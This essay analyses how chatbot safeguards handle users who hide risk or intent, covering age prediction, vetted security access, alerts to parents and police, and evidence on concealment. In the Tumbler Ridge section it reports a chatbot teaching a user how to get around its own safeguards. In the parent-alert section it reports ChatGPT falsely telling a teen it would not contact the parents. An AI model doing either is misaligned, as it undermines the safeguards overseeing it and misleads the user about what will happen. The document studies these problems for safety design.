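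The miss rate may be higher than the 12% average among minors who lie about their age. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported tests of accounts registered as adults. None moved to the teen version over many days of testing, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The test accounts may have lacked other signs of a young user, such as typical hours of use, so real teenagers might fare differently. Still, a stated age of 13 is about as strong a signal as text can give, and a prediction system that doesn't act on it would miss many young people who aren't trying to hide their age from the chatbot.

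### Checking a face or an identity document

Adults whom ChatGPT has moved to the teen version can prove their age through the company Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it, so a mistake in verification may go uncorrected.

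Checking age from a selfie without a document still relies on inference, because software has to estimate the person's age from their face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software. One test, Challenge 25, is modelled on shops that ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. It measures how often the software judges someone close to 17 to be 25 or older. NIST calls this a false positive, but in monitoring for minors it is a missed case.

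Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in one update to NIST's results was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. The rates Biometric Update reported from NIST's first results, published in 2024, ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%. These figures are for software that companies submitted to NIST and may not match Persona's accuracy.

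Challenge 25 has such a low miss rate partly because it sets the threshold far above the legal age. The software can correctly estimate that someone is 21 and still send them for a further check. A service that relied on it would therefore have to ask many young adults for documents or treat them as minors.

### Proving a profession to get sensitive help

A security engineer and a criminal can send a chatbot the same request for help breaking into a computer system. Anthropic's generally available models respond to this problem by blocking most such work, whoever asks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Professionals who need more can apply for it. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of October 2026, set three levels of access:

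| Level | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also evidence of qualified testers, accreditation or a security programme | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Also authority to test critical systems, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

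Individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, with two levels of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to users approved for the higher level, completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests. The general model it was built on completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with the lower level of access. At the lower level OpenAI removed the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused most of the requests.

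These programmes make a cover story much less useful. If a general model blocks the request anyway, a user gains little by telling it "I'm a security researcher" and so has less reason to lie. In strategic classification terms, the value of getting past the filter with words alone falls sharply.

However, a passport and a certificate can prove who someone is and what they can do, but not what they intend. An employee at a respected security firm could misuse the access, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Both companies therefore also monitor the people they approve. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make it harder for someone else to take over an approved account.

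Biology programmes depend more on the applicant's word. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, whose identity OpenAI can verify. Applicants describe their own research purpose, which must fit the institution's mission, and declare that their answers are true. OpenAI can ask for more documents, and a false answer breaches the contract. This gives an established institution a strong reason to be honest, since it has a reputation and money to lose, but gives much less reason to someone who joined it to misuse its access.

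### When does a refusal to prove something count as evidence?

If honest people can easily prove a claim, it seems natural to suspect anyone who doesn't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this idea, now called the unraveling argument, in 1981 papers about sellers who know more than buyers.

Suppose sellers have goods whose quality is anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally common. A seller can stay silent or prove the quality at no cost, but cannot fake the proof. Buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, the average, so any seller with better goods would gain by proving their quality. The average among the silent sellers would then be 25, so everyone above 25 would also have a reason to prove theirs. This continues until only the sellers with the worst goods are silent, and buyers can safely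 assume that silence means bad goods.

The argument breaks down when proof is expensive. Suppose proving quality costs k, and everyone with quality above some level t does it. Silent sellers then have an average quality of t/2, which is what buyers pay them. A seller exactly at t is indifferent between the two options, so

t − k = t/2, which gives t = 2k

If proof costs 10, sellers whose goods are worth less than 20 stay silent, and buyers are right to think poorly of those goods. If it costs 30, everyone with goods worth less than 60 stays silent, including many with decent goods. If it costs 50 or more, no seller gains from proving quality, so buyers can't learn anything about quality from a seller's silence.

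Age checks work much the same way, except that people have reasons besides money to refuse. Suppose a service asks 900 adults and 100 minors for proof of adulthood, and no minor can produce it.

| Adults who don't offer proof | Adults without proof | Minors without proof | Share of those without proof who are minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
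| All | 900 | 100 | 10% |

If 10% of users are minors and every adult offers proof of age, everyone without proof is a minor. If even one adult in five holds back, most of the people without proof are adults. If no adult offers proof, a person without it is no more likely to be a minor than the 10% base rate.

Adults have several good reasons not to verify their age. Some don't have an accepted document or a working camera. Others object on principle, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resented having to give more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. Verification can also be unavailable to a user. OpenAI offers it to adults whom a new prediction has moved to the teen version, but availability varies for other accounts, so a missing check on those accounts is not evidence about the user.

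The same is true of professionals. An independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access at all, and a new testing firm may have to wait a year to meet the registration rule. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. People also can't offer proof if they don't know what would count. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports such uncertainty about a US government programme that gives companies early access to unreleased models, so a company's absence from that list is only weak evidence that it is untrustworthy.

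The argument fails for suicidal thoughts because nobody can prove that they are not suicidal. A person with nothing to hide can't show that they differ from someone concealing a plan, so a chatbot that treated silence about suicide as a warning sign would have to suspect nearly everyone who uses it. The argument is just as weak for many cover stories. A published novelist could show that they write fiction, but an unpublished one couldn't, and neither could prove why they want the answer to a particular question.

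### Privacy, unequal errors and users who leave

Inference and verification intrude on privacy in different ways. ChatGPT's age prediction examines the habits of people who never agreed to an age check, while verification requires more sensitive information, but only once and with the user's knowledge. OpenAI gives some users a choice, since verifying their age exempts them from prediction. I expect many people would prefer a brief check of their passport to continual analysis of their habits, but someone who doesn't trust the company with a passport may reasonably prefer the opposite.

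Identity checks can also discourage people from disclosing things they are ashamed of. British military personnel, for example, reported fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder when they had to give their names. Requiring a passport before a chatbot discusses suicide would make users' identities and ages more certain, but those users might conceal suicidal thoughts more often.

Errors also affect some groups more than others. Biometric Update reported that differences between demographic groups were shrinking in newer face software, but software with a small average error can still have a larger one for a particular group. Health records could have a similar bias. Black respondents in Rodriguez's survey were much less likely than white respondents to have told anyone about suicidal thoughts, so a program that learns from past disclosures may miss more Black people who have such thoughts.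 Vetting favours large, established organisations, which already have the certificates and registrations that a lone researcher lacks.

The consequences of an error matter as much as its frequency. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version loses some content until they verify their age, whereas a minor wrongly placed in the adult version loses protections without anyone noticing. A service might therefore accept misplacing several adults to avoid misplacing one minor. This reasoning is harder to apply to security work, where wrongly blocking an engineer may leave a real weakness unrepaired.

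Strict checks can also drive people away. If a share L of minors leave for a service with no safeguards, and the original service detects a share s of those who stay, then it protects only

(1 − L) × s

of the minors it started with. Suppose a service detects 88% of minors with age prediction alone and could detect 98% by demanding documents from everyone. The stricter check protects more minors only if fewer than about 10% of them leave because of it (1 − 0.88 / 0.98 ≈ 0.10). The service would find it hard to measure this, because its own detection rate would look better than ever while the young people who left disappeared from its data.

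If a criminal gives up on a security model because they can't pass the vetting, the company has at least denied them that model, even if they find a weaker one elsewhere. But if a chatbot asks for identification and a suicidal person leaves as a result, the company loses its only chance to help them through the chatbot.

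## Do alerts to relatives, reviewers or police make users hide more?

Alerts probably make some users hide more, but nobody seems to have measured the effect among people who talk to chatbots. The closest evidence, from web searches, doctors' offices and laws that require therapists to report threats, suggests that people hold back when they know someone may act on what they say, though estimates of how many vary widely. An alert can still be worthwhile if it helps the people it reaches enough.

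### What can follow a flag in ChatGPT

When automated systems flag a ChatGPT conversation or account, trained reviewers assess it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. If users may be at risk of harming themselves, ChatGPT suggests crisis services, and OpenAI sometimes alerts a parent or someone the user has chosen.

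At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

| Response | Main trigger | What the user must do beforehand | How it can fail |
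|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to a parent | Signs of acute distress in a teenager | Link accounts with a parent | The teenager unlinks the accounts |
| Alert to a Trusted Contact | A serious concern about self-harm in an adult | Choose a contact, who must accept | Either person withdraws |
| Ended chat or paused account | An apparent fixation on violence | Nothing | The user moves to another service |
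| Ban | Use of ChatGPT to plan violence, or another serious violation | Nothing | The user gets another account |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Nothing | The user stops writing about it in ChatGPT |

The two alerts meant for people in distress cover only those who consented in advance. The other three responses need no consent, but OpenAI can only act on what people write while they are still using ChatGPT. Ending a chat or banning a user may stop someone from getting ChatGPT's help with an attack, but it also stops the messages that the monitor relies on.

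### Alerts to parents

Teenagers decide whether to link their account to a parent's, and they can unlink it at any time. The US child safety group Common Sense Media writes in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's alerts to parents for a report it published in October 2026. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts for fictional teenagers and linked each one to a parent's account before the first conversation. They wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for periods ranging from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but none of these accounts produced an alert.

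Alerts did arrive on two older accounts that the group used for weeks of other tests. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis referral. These produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first such prompt. After the launch, 251 such prompts on another account produced two more alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither later alert gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, which would make it harder for a parent to know how urgently to act.

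Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months may not trigger an alert the first time they mention suicide.

OpenAI offered a different explanation. It told Common Sense Media that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and it has since added this to a help article. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, so the delay can't be the whole explanation. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation, but the report doesn't say how many accounts had been linked for less than three hours and how many for longer, and the idea that history matters rests on only two accounts. The testers also couldn't see whether the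 software had missed the messages or a reviewer had read them and decided against an alert.

More alerts would not always be better. One of the fictional teenagers was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and in one test message, the writer warned that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A real girl in her position might be safer without an alert to him, and if she expected one, she would have a strong reason to say nothing.

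In another test, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact the parents, even though alerts were switched on. Such a promise may help a teenager open up, but if the parents then get an alert, the teenager will have good reason not to believe ChatGPT again and may warn friends too.

### Choosing someone to tell in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Trusted Contact, a feature launched in May 2026 that lets adult users name one adult who can be alerted to a serious concern about self-harm. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If the automated system later detects such a concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets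 a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes no part of the chat.

This design should discourage disclosure less than a compulsory alert would, because people who dread their family finding out don't have to sign up, and those who do sign up know roughly what their contact will learn. The warning also gives users a chance to reach their contact before the alert does, although a frightened user could instead take back what they said or remove the contact.

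But few people may know about ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter who already used ChatGPT checked with her editor and several other users, and none of them had ever seen a prompt about it. A colleague then set up a new account and saw no mention of it either. When they asked ChatGPT about the feature in voice mode, it first suggested that they were thinking of a different app.

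OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. A suggestion made during a crisis comes late, because the contact still has to accept. One suicide prevention researcher told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

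A second psychologist doubted that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up for Trusted Contact if a chatbot suggested it, partly because they often feel like a burden. It may therefore work best for people who already have someone they would talk to.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before dying by suicide. DW reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

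O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Reviewers considered referring it to the police but only banned it, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. CGTN (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees had debated whether to tell the police.

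The monitor had therefore found the account, and the disagreement was about the threshold for a stronger response. By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI gave the same reason in its public statement in April. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the same account under the new criteria, it would refer the account to the police.

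The letter dates the work on the criteria to several months earlier, so at least some of it probably came before the attack. But the account had already been banned by then, and the letter doesn't mention any review of old cases under the new criteria.

The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found a second account only after the police had released the shooter's name. O'Leary promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds for automated flags. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, a journalist reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

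OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". A referral might have prevented the attack, but that would have depended on what the police found and what they could legally do about it. We also can't tell from this case whether the ban made the shooter more guarded, because O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what was in the second account.

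### Two hundred police referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so that is about one referral for every five million. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and has promised a safety report in early 2027.

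In one case that OpenAI linked to, the authorities accused a farmer in Brazil of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

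The referral may have saved the boy's life if his father was planning to kill him, but if the father had no such plan, an innocent man lost almost two months of freedom. People who read about the case will learn that a conversation with ChatGPT can lead to an arrest. They may think this is far more common than one referral in five million suggests, and what they believe will affect how openly they write.

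Governments can also ask OpenAI for information about users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. A cautious user has little reason to care whether the government asked for the information or OpenAI volunteered it.

### When a stronger response helps fewer people

Suppose a service can choose between a mild response, such as showing a crisis line, and a strong one, such as alerting a relative. Let h be the share of detected people whom the response helps. The share of all people at risk who get help is h multiplied by the monitor's overall sensitivity:

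H = h × [s_o − c × (s_o − s_h)]

As before, c is the concealment rate, and s_o and s_h are the sensitivities among open and concealing users. All the inputs below are invented. The monitor detects 90% of open users and 10% of those who conceal.

| | Mild response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment rate (c) | 30% | 70% |
| People at risk whom the monitor detects | 66% | 34% |
| Detected people whom the response helps (h) | 20% | 35% |
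| People at risk who get help (H) | 13.2% | 11.9% |

The strong response is much better for each person it reaches, but it helps fewer people because the monitor detects only about half as many. A pilot study could easily miss this. If the service tried the strong response on a small group who didn't know about it, c would stay at 30% and the response would help 23.1% of those at risk. As users learned about the response, the gain would shrink and then become a loss.

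With these inputs, the strong response is better if c is below about 65%. If c were 70%, the strong response would have to help 39% of the people detected, instead of 35%, to match the mild one.

An opt-in alert can avoid much of this problem. If c stays at 30% and 10 of every 100 people at risk, all of them open users, sign up for the strong response while the rest get the mild one, the service helps 14.6% of those at risk, more than either response in the table. If 35 of every 100 sign up, it helps 17.9%. These figures assume that nobody becomes more guarded just because the option exists, which seems plausible but could be wrong if users don't realise that it is optional.

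The model leaves out false alarms, which do much more harm when they lead to a police visit than when the user is only given a phone number. It also counts all help equally, although preventing a death matters far more than giving someone a useful phone number.

### Do people hold back when someone may act?

Some of the best evidence about behaviour comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much internet activity the US government could monitor. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell abruptly. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that Google searches fell most for terms that people rated as both personally sensitive and likely to interest the government.

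These studies measured what people did, and most of those people had presumably done nothing wrong. But reading about terrorism is different from telling someone about your own suicidal thoughts, because a curious reader loses little by skipping an article, while someone in distress may badly need to talk. Searches also fluctuate with the news, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to fear.

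Duty-to-warn laws, which require therapists in some US states to act when a patient threatens someone, are a closer comparison for police referrals. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states before and after they introduced such laws and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%. Potentially violent patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists or avoided therapy altogether, or therapists may have avoided treating them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and states that adopted the laws may have differed in other ways.

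I am cautious about applying that result to ChatGPT. Therapy can prevent violence, so a patient who stays away loses something valuable. A user who stops discussing an attack with a chatbot may lose much less, and might also lose help with carrying it out.

Evidence on mandatory reporting of domestic violence relies on people's memories. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people who had contacted a US domestic violence hotline. More than a third said that fear of a mandatory report had kept them from asking someone for help. All of them had still contacted the hotline, so the laws may have pushed some people towards a more private service without stopping them from seeking help altogether. The survey would have missed anyone who told nobody.

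Studies of confidentiality warnings mostly measure intentions. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 Californian teenagers to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised it with limits in another, and didn't mention it in the third. About 47% of those who heard either promise said they would be willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. Fewer teenagers said they would return to the doctor after the limited promise (62%) than after the unlimited one (72%).

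The teenagers were imagining a visit, so they might act differently with a real secret. The earlier military studies are better on this point because they recorded actual answers.

The model's results differ widely depending on which study's figures are used. In Ford's study, the share of teenagers unwilling to talk was about 7.5 percentage points higher without a promise of confidentiality. If an alert raised c by the same amount, from 30% to 37.5%, the strong response would help 21% of those at risk, many more than the mild one. The data on returning US soldiers suggest a much larger effect. If the anonymous survey was accurate for the whole brigade, about 74% of those with suicidal thoughts concealed them on the official form. On the most cautious assumption about soldiers who didn't take the survey, the figure was about 48%. The break-even point of 65% lies between these two estimates.

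Soldiers had careers to protect and wanted to go home, so their concealment rate is probably too high for most ChatGPT users. It may be closer to the rate for pilots or parents in custody disputes. An alert to a friend the user chose is also much less threatening than an entry in a military record. I therefore expect c to rise only a little for Trusted Contact and more for compulsory alerts to family or police, but this is a guess based on other settings.

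OpenAI could test this more directly by showing randomly chosen users a clear explanation of Trusted Contact or police referrals, then comparing how often they and other users later mention suicidal thoughts. If disclosures fell, people might be hiding more or might have found help elsewhere, so OpenAI would then need a confidential survey to distinguish the two. Comparing the months before and after a new alert would be less reliable, since the models and the people using them also change.

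### People who want someone to notice

Some people want the kind of response that others fear. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with members of peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Whiteside told NPR that participants wanted to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly, for times when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. The prospect of an alert might give them a reason to tell the chatbot about those thoughts, though these are only stated wishes, and people in a support group have already chosen to talk to others.

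An alert could also warn someone who doesn't realise how serious the danger is. The people close to Sophie Rottenberg, for example, didn't know what she was telling ChatGPT. If she had agreed to let it contact a friend, the friend might have reached her in time. But she might equally have refused, or stopped using ChatGPT as a therapist once she knew about the alerts.

The strongest argument for alerts is that averages can hide differences in what is at stake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have suicidal thoughts and 100 of them are in immediate danger. Among the people the monitor detects in that group, a crisis line's number helps 5% and an alert to a relative helps 50%. Those it detects among the other 900 get the crisis line's number with or without alerts, and it helps 20% of them. As in the earlier example, concealment rises from 30% to 70% in both groups once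 people know about the alerts.

| People who get help | Crisis line only | Alerts for those in immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 100 in immediate danger | 3 | 17 |
| Of the other 900 | 119 | 61 |

With alerts, the monitor finds only about half as many people in immediate danger, yet 14 more of them get help. However, 58 people who are not in immediate danger miss out on help. Anyone who cares mainly about preventing deaths this week would choose the alerts. The choice is harder over a longer period, because some of those 58 people may later be in immediate danger, and by then they will have learned not to mention it.

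## How should AI safeguards be designed if some users will hide?

No chatbot will detect every user who hides, so developers also have to plan for the users it misses. They have to decide which protections everyone gets, how safe it is to tell the chatbot the truth, what the chatbot should infer when it detects no sign of risk, and how to look for missed cases.

### Protections that don't need detection

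A bridge barrier protects people whether or not they have told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* covers barriers and also measures that need more cooperation. Signs and crisis telephones depend on the person seeking help, while staff training and surveillance depend on somebody noticing the person in time.

*Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings* (Hemmer, Meier and Reisch, 2017) studied 15 Swiss sites before and after the authorities secured them. Suicides fell by an average of 69% at the 11 sites with barriers and 77% at the four with safety nets. Measures that left part of a site open were less effective. Removing a barrier seems to have the opposite effect. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* reports that suicides at a bridge in Auckland rose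 five-fold after its barrier was removed.

People might go elsewhere. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 reviews, describes one review in which deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at sites nearby, a net decrease. Another analysis estimated a 46% rise at other sites. This was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so the analysis can't rule out substantial displacement. Barriers may still save lives because many crises are short, as the earlier ten-minute figure from survivors suggests.

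The evidence on other limits is more mixed. In the better studies, bans on highly hazardous pesticides lowered overall suicide rates by 7% to 45%. Smaller packs of a common painkiller reduced hospital admissions, but the effect on deaths was less clear. Firearm restrictions had small effects in weak studies. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to refuse details of suicide methods to everyone, whatever reason they give. A cover story then gains the user nothing, and the chatbot doesn't have to work out who is really a novelist. Other defaults are possible too:

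| Default for every user | What it might prevent | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| No details of suicide methods, even in fiction | A cover story that works | Writers, clinicians and researchers must look elsewhere |
| Time limits on conversations | Hours of confiding in nobody else | People lose access in the middle of a task |
| No memory of earlier conversations | A chatbot that keeps returning to a user's despair | People must explain themselves again |
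| No encouragement to keep secrets or rely only on the chatbot | Isolation from other people | Very little |

The comparison with bridges is imperfect because a barrier blocks an act, while a refusal only withholds information that the user may find with a search engine. Displacement is therefore probably easier. None of the reviews in Steeg's overview covered chatbots.

Even a weak default can be worthwhile, because concealment doesn't reduce its effect. Suppose 200 users are at risk. In the earlier example of a mild response, showing a crisis line would help about 26 of them if 30% concealed their suicidal thoughts, but only about 14 if 70% did. A default that helped 8% of people at risk would help 16 in either case.

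However, the default also applies to the other 9,800 users, who can reasonably object to losing something because of a danger they don't pose. This objection is weak against a refusal to describe suicide methods, because few people need such details and professionals who do could apply for vetted access, but it is much stronger against time limits.

A new California law shows how restrictive broad defaults can be for adults. Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, requires companies that offer companion chatbots either to determine each user's age or to give everyone children's protections. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. A company that chose to protect everyone would have to keep those limits for each adult until it actually knew that the person was an adult, so most companies will probably prefer to check ages.

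The law also requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default. But the law's definition of memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety, so notes like OpenAI's safety summaries would probably remain legal.

### Making it safer to tell

A default safeguard can't reveal what is wrong or help someone get treatment, so people still need good reasons to disclose a problem. One is that disclosure leads to something useful.

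The best evidence comes from hospitals that used safety plans. A safety plan is a written list, in the patient's own words, of ways to cope and people to contact in a crisis, in the order to try them. Barbara Stanley and colleagues tested safety plans with follow-up calls in a 2018 study of US veterans. Psychiatric News describes the study's design. In 2017, Ivan Miller and colleagues published the results of ED-SAFE, which screened all emergency patients and provided a plan and calls for those at risk. Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (2017) reports the main findings.

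| | Stanley and colleagues | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Nine veterans' emergency departments | Emergency departments at eight hospitals |
| Patients | 1,640 adults who had a suicidal crisis but did not need admission | Adults who reported current suicidal ideation or an attempt in the past week |
| Intervention | Safety plan and follow-up calls, at five departments | Universal screening, a safety plan, and a year of calls to the patient and someone close to them |
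| Comparison | Usual care at the other four | An earlier phase of usual care |
| Result | 3.03% showed suicidal behaviour within six months, against 5.29% | About 20% fewer patients attempted suicide, and total attempts fell by about 30% |

*Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement* (Hoffman, 2018) reports the veterans' figures, which imply one fewer patient with suicidal behaviour for every 44 who received the intervention. Neither study assigned patients at random, so differences between the hospitals or changes over time could explain part of the results. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, a November 2025 review, describes stronger evidence from a later randomised trial in eight emergency departments. More screening and safety planning there reduced suicides and suicide-related health care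 visits by 43%.

Asking everyone also finds people whom staff would otherwise miss. *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* (DeVylder, Ryan et al., 2019) studied 15,003 emergency patients aged 8 to 18 and found that screening more than doubled the detection of suicide risk. But screening can't help someone who answers no. According to *Characteristics differentiating near-term multiple, distal multiple, and single suicide attempters*, everyone in ED-SAFE had screened positive, so the trial provides no evidence about patients who concealed their thoughts. The hospital studies show that patients who disclose suicidal thoughts can get effective help, but they don't show that the prospect of help makes patients more likely to disclose them.

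A chatbot could cheaply reproduce the written safety plan, but the follow-up calls may matter more. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review from July 2026, concludes that safety planning seems to work better with follow-up or coordinated care than alone. Follow-up and coordinated care also cost more than the plan itself, and *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes ED-SAFE as hard to sustain without research support.

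Some responses take a clinician almost no effort but discourage patients from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Doctors once commonly asked suicidal patients to sign a "no-suicide contract", promising not to harm themselves. *Safety Planning*, a review about patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, found no evidence that these contracts work and warns that patients may hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. A chatbot that asks a user to promise to stay safe could also lead the user to hide such thoughts.

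The users most likely to hide need to know what will happen if they say yes. Before asking, a chatbot should tell them truthfully whether a reviewer may read the conversation and whether anyone outside the company could hear about it. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) similarly advises staff who have to break a patient's confidentiality to tell the patient where possible and to keep involving them in decisions about their care.

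The response should also depend on how serious the danger is. If a user mentions a passing wish to be dead, the chatbot might talk with them and offer support, but it might connect a user who plans to kill themselves tonight directly to a crisis line. If a user turns the offer down, the chatbot should ask why. Someone who can't afford another hospital bill, for example, might accept a free text service. The chatbots in Nepal's study almost never asked.

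People may also find it easier to signal distress than to describe it. NICE suggests that patients agree a safe word, phrase or emoji with their family or carers for times when they can't describe their distress. A chatbot could offer "I'd rather not say" alongside yes and no, so that an ambivalent user doesn't have to lie. This is untested, and some people who would have said yes might choose the easier answer instead.

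Telling people honestly what disclosure will lead to also tells them what to hide. In Ford's experiment, hearing about the limits of confidentiality put off some teenagers. But a chatbot that may send an alert can't truthfully promise secrecy. If an honest description frightens too many people away, the developer should reconsider the response itself rather than make the description less honest.

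### What to conclude when there is no flag

In the invented example at the start, the monitor left 9,410 people unflagged, and 100 of them had the hidden state. An unflagged person's risk was about 1.1%, compared with 2% overall. But those 100 were half of all the people with the hidden state, so a chatbot that relaxed its protections for unflagged users would remove protection from half of the people who needed it.

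NICE, which publishes clinical guidance for England, takes a similar view of risk scores. It tells staff not to use risk assessment tools, or low, medium and high risk categories, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Its committee concluded that the tools can't predict accurately, that wrongly refusing care can lead to more self-harm, and that labels make risk look fixed when it changes. NICE advises staff to assess each patient's needs and safety instead.

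Critics can reply that hospitals don't have enough staff to help everyone at once, so they must choose. NICE's committee thought that contact within 48 hours would be ideal for every patient, but it worried about capacity and gave priority to people with ongoing safety concerns. Clinicians must still identify those people partly from what patients tell them, so a patient who conceals suicidal thoughts can miss out on priority under this system too.

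When help is scarce, staff can also direct it much better with a risk score than by choosing patients at random. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will seriously harm themselves soon, and staff have time to phone 100. Calling 100 patients at random would reach about two of the 20. A program with the average accuracy that Spittal and colleagues found for suicide (45% sensitivity and 95% specificity) would flag 58 patients, including nine of the 20. Staff could phone those 58 and 42 others chosen at random, which would reach nine or ten of the 20.

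If only flagged patients got care, 11 of the 20 would go home with none. A hospital could reasonably use the score to decide whom to phone first, as long as every patient still got an assessment and a way to come back. This is more permissive than NICE's rule, and a busy hospital might gradually start treating a low score as a reason to do less.

This problem is easier for chatbots because asking a user another question costs the company almost nothing, so it needn't use a score to decide whom to ask. Human reviewers are scarce, so a company could use scores to choose which conversations they read first, while reserving some of their time for unflagged conversations.

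### Looking for the people the monitor misses

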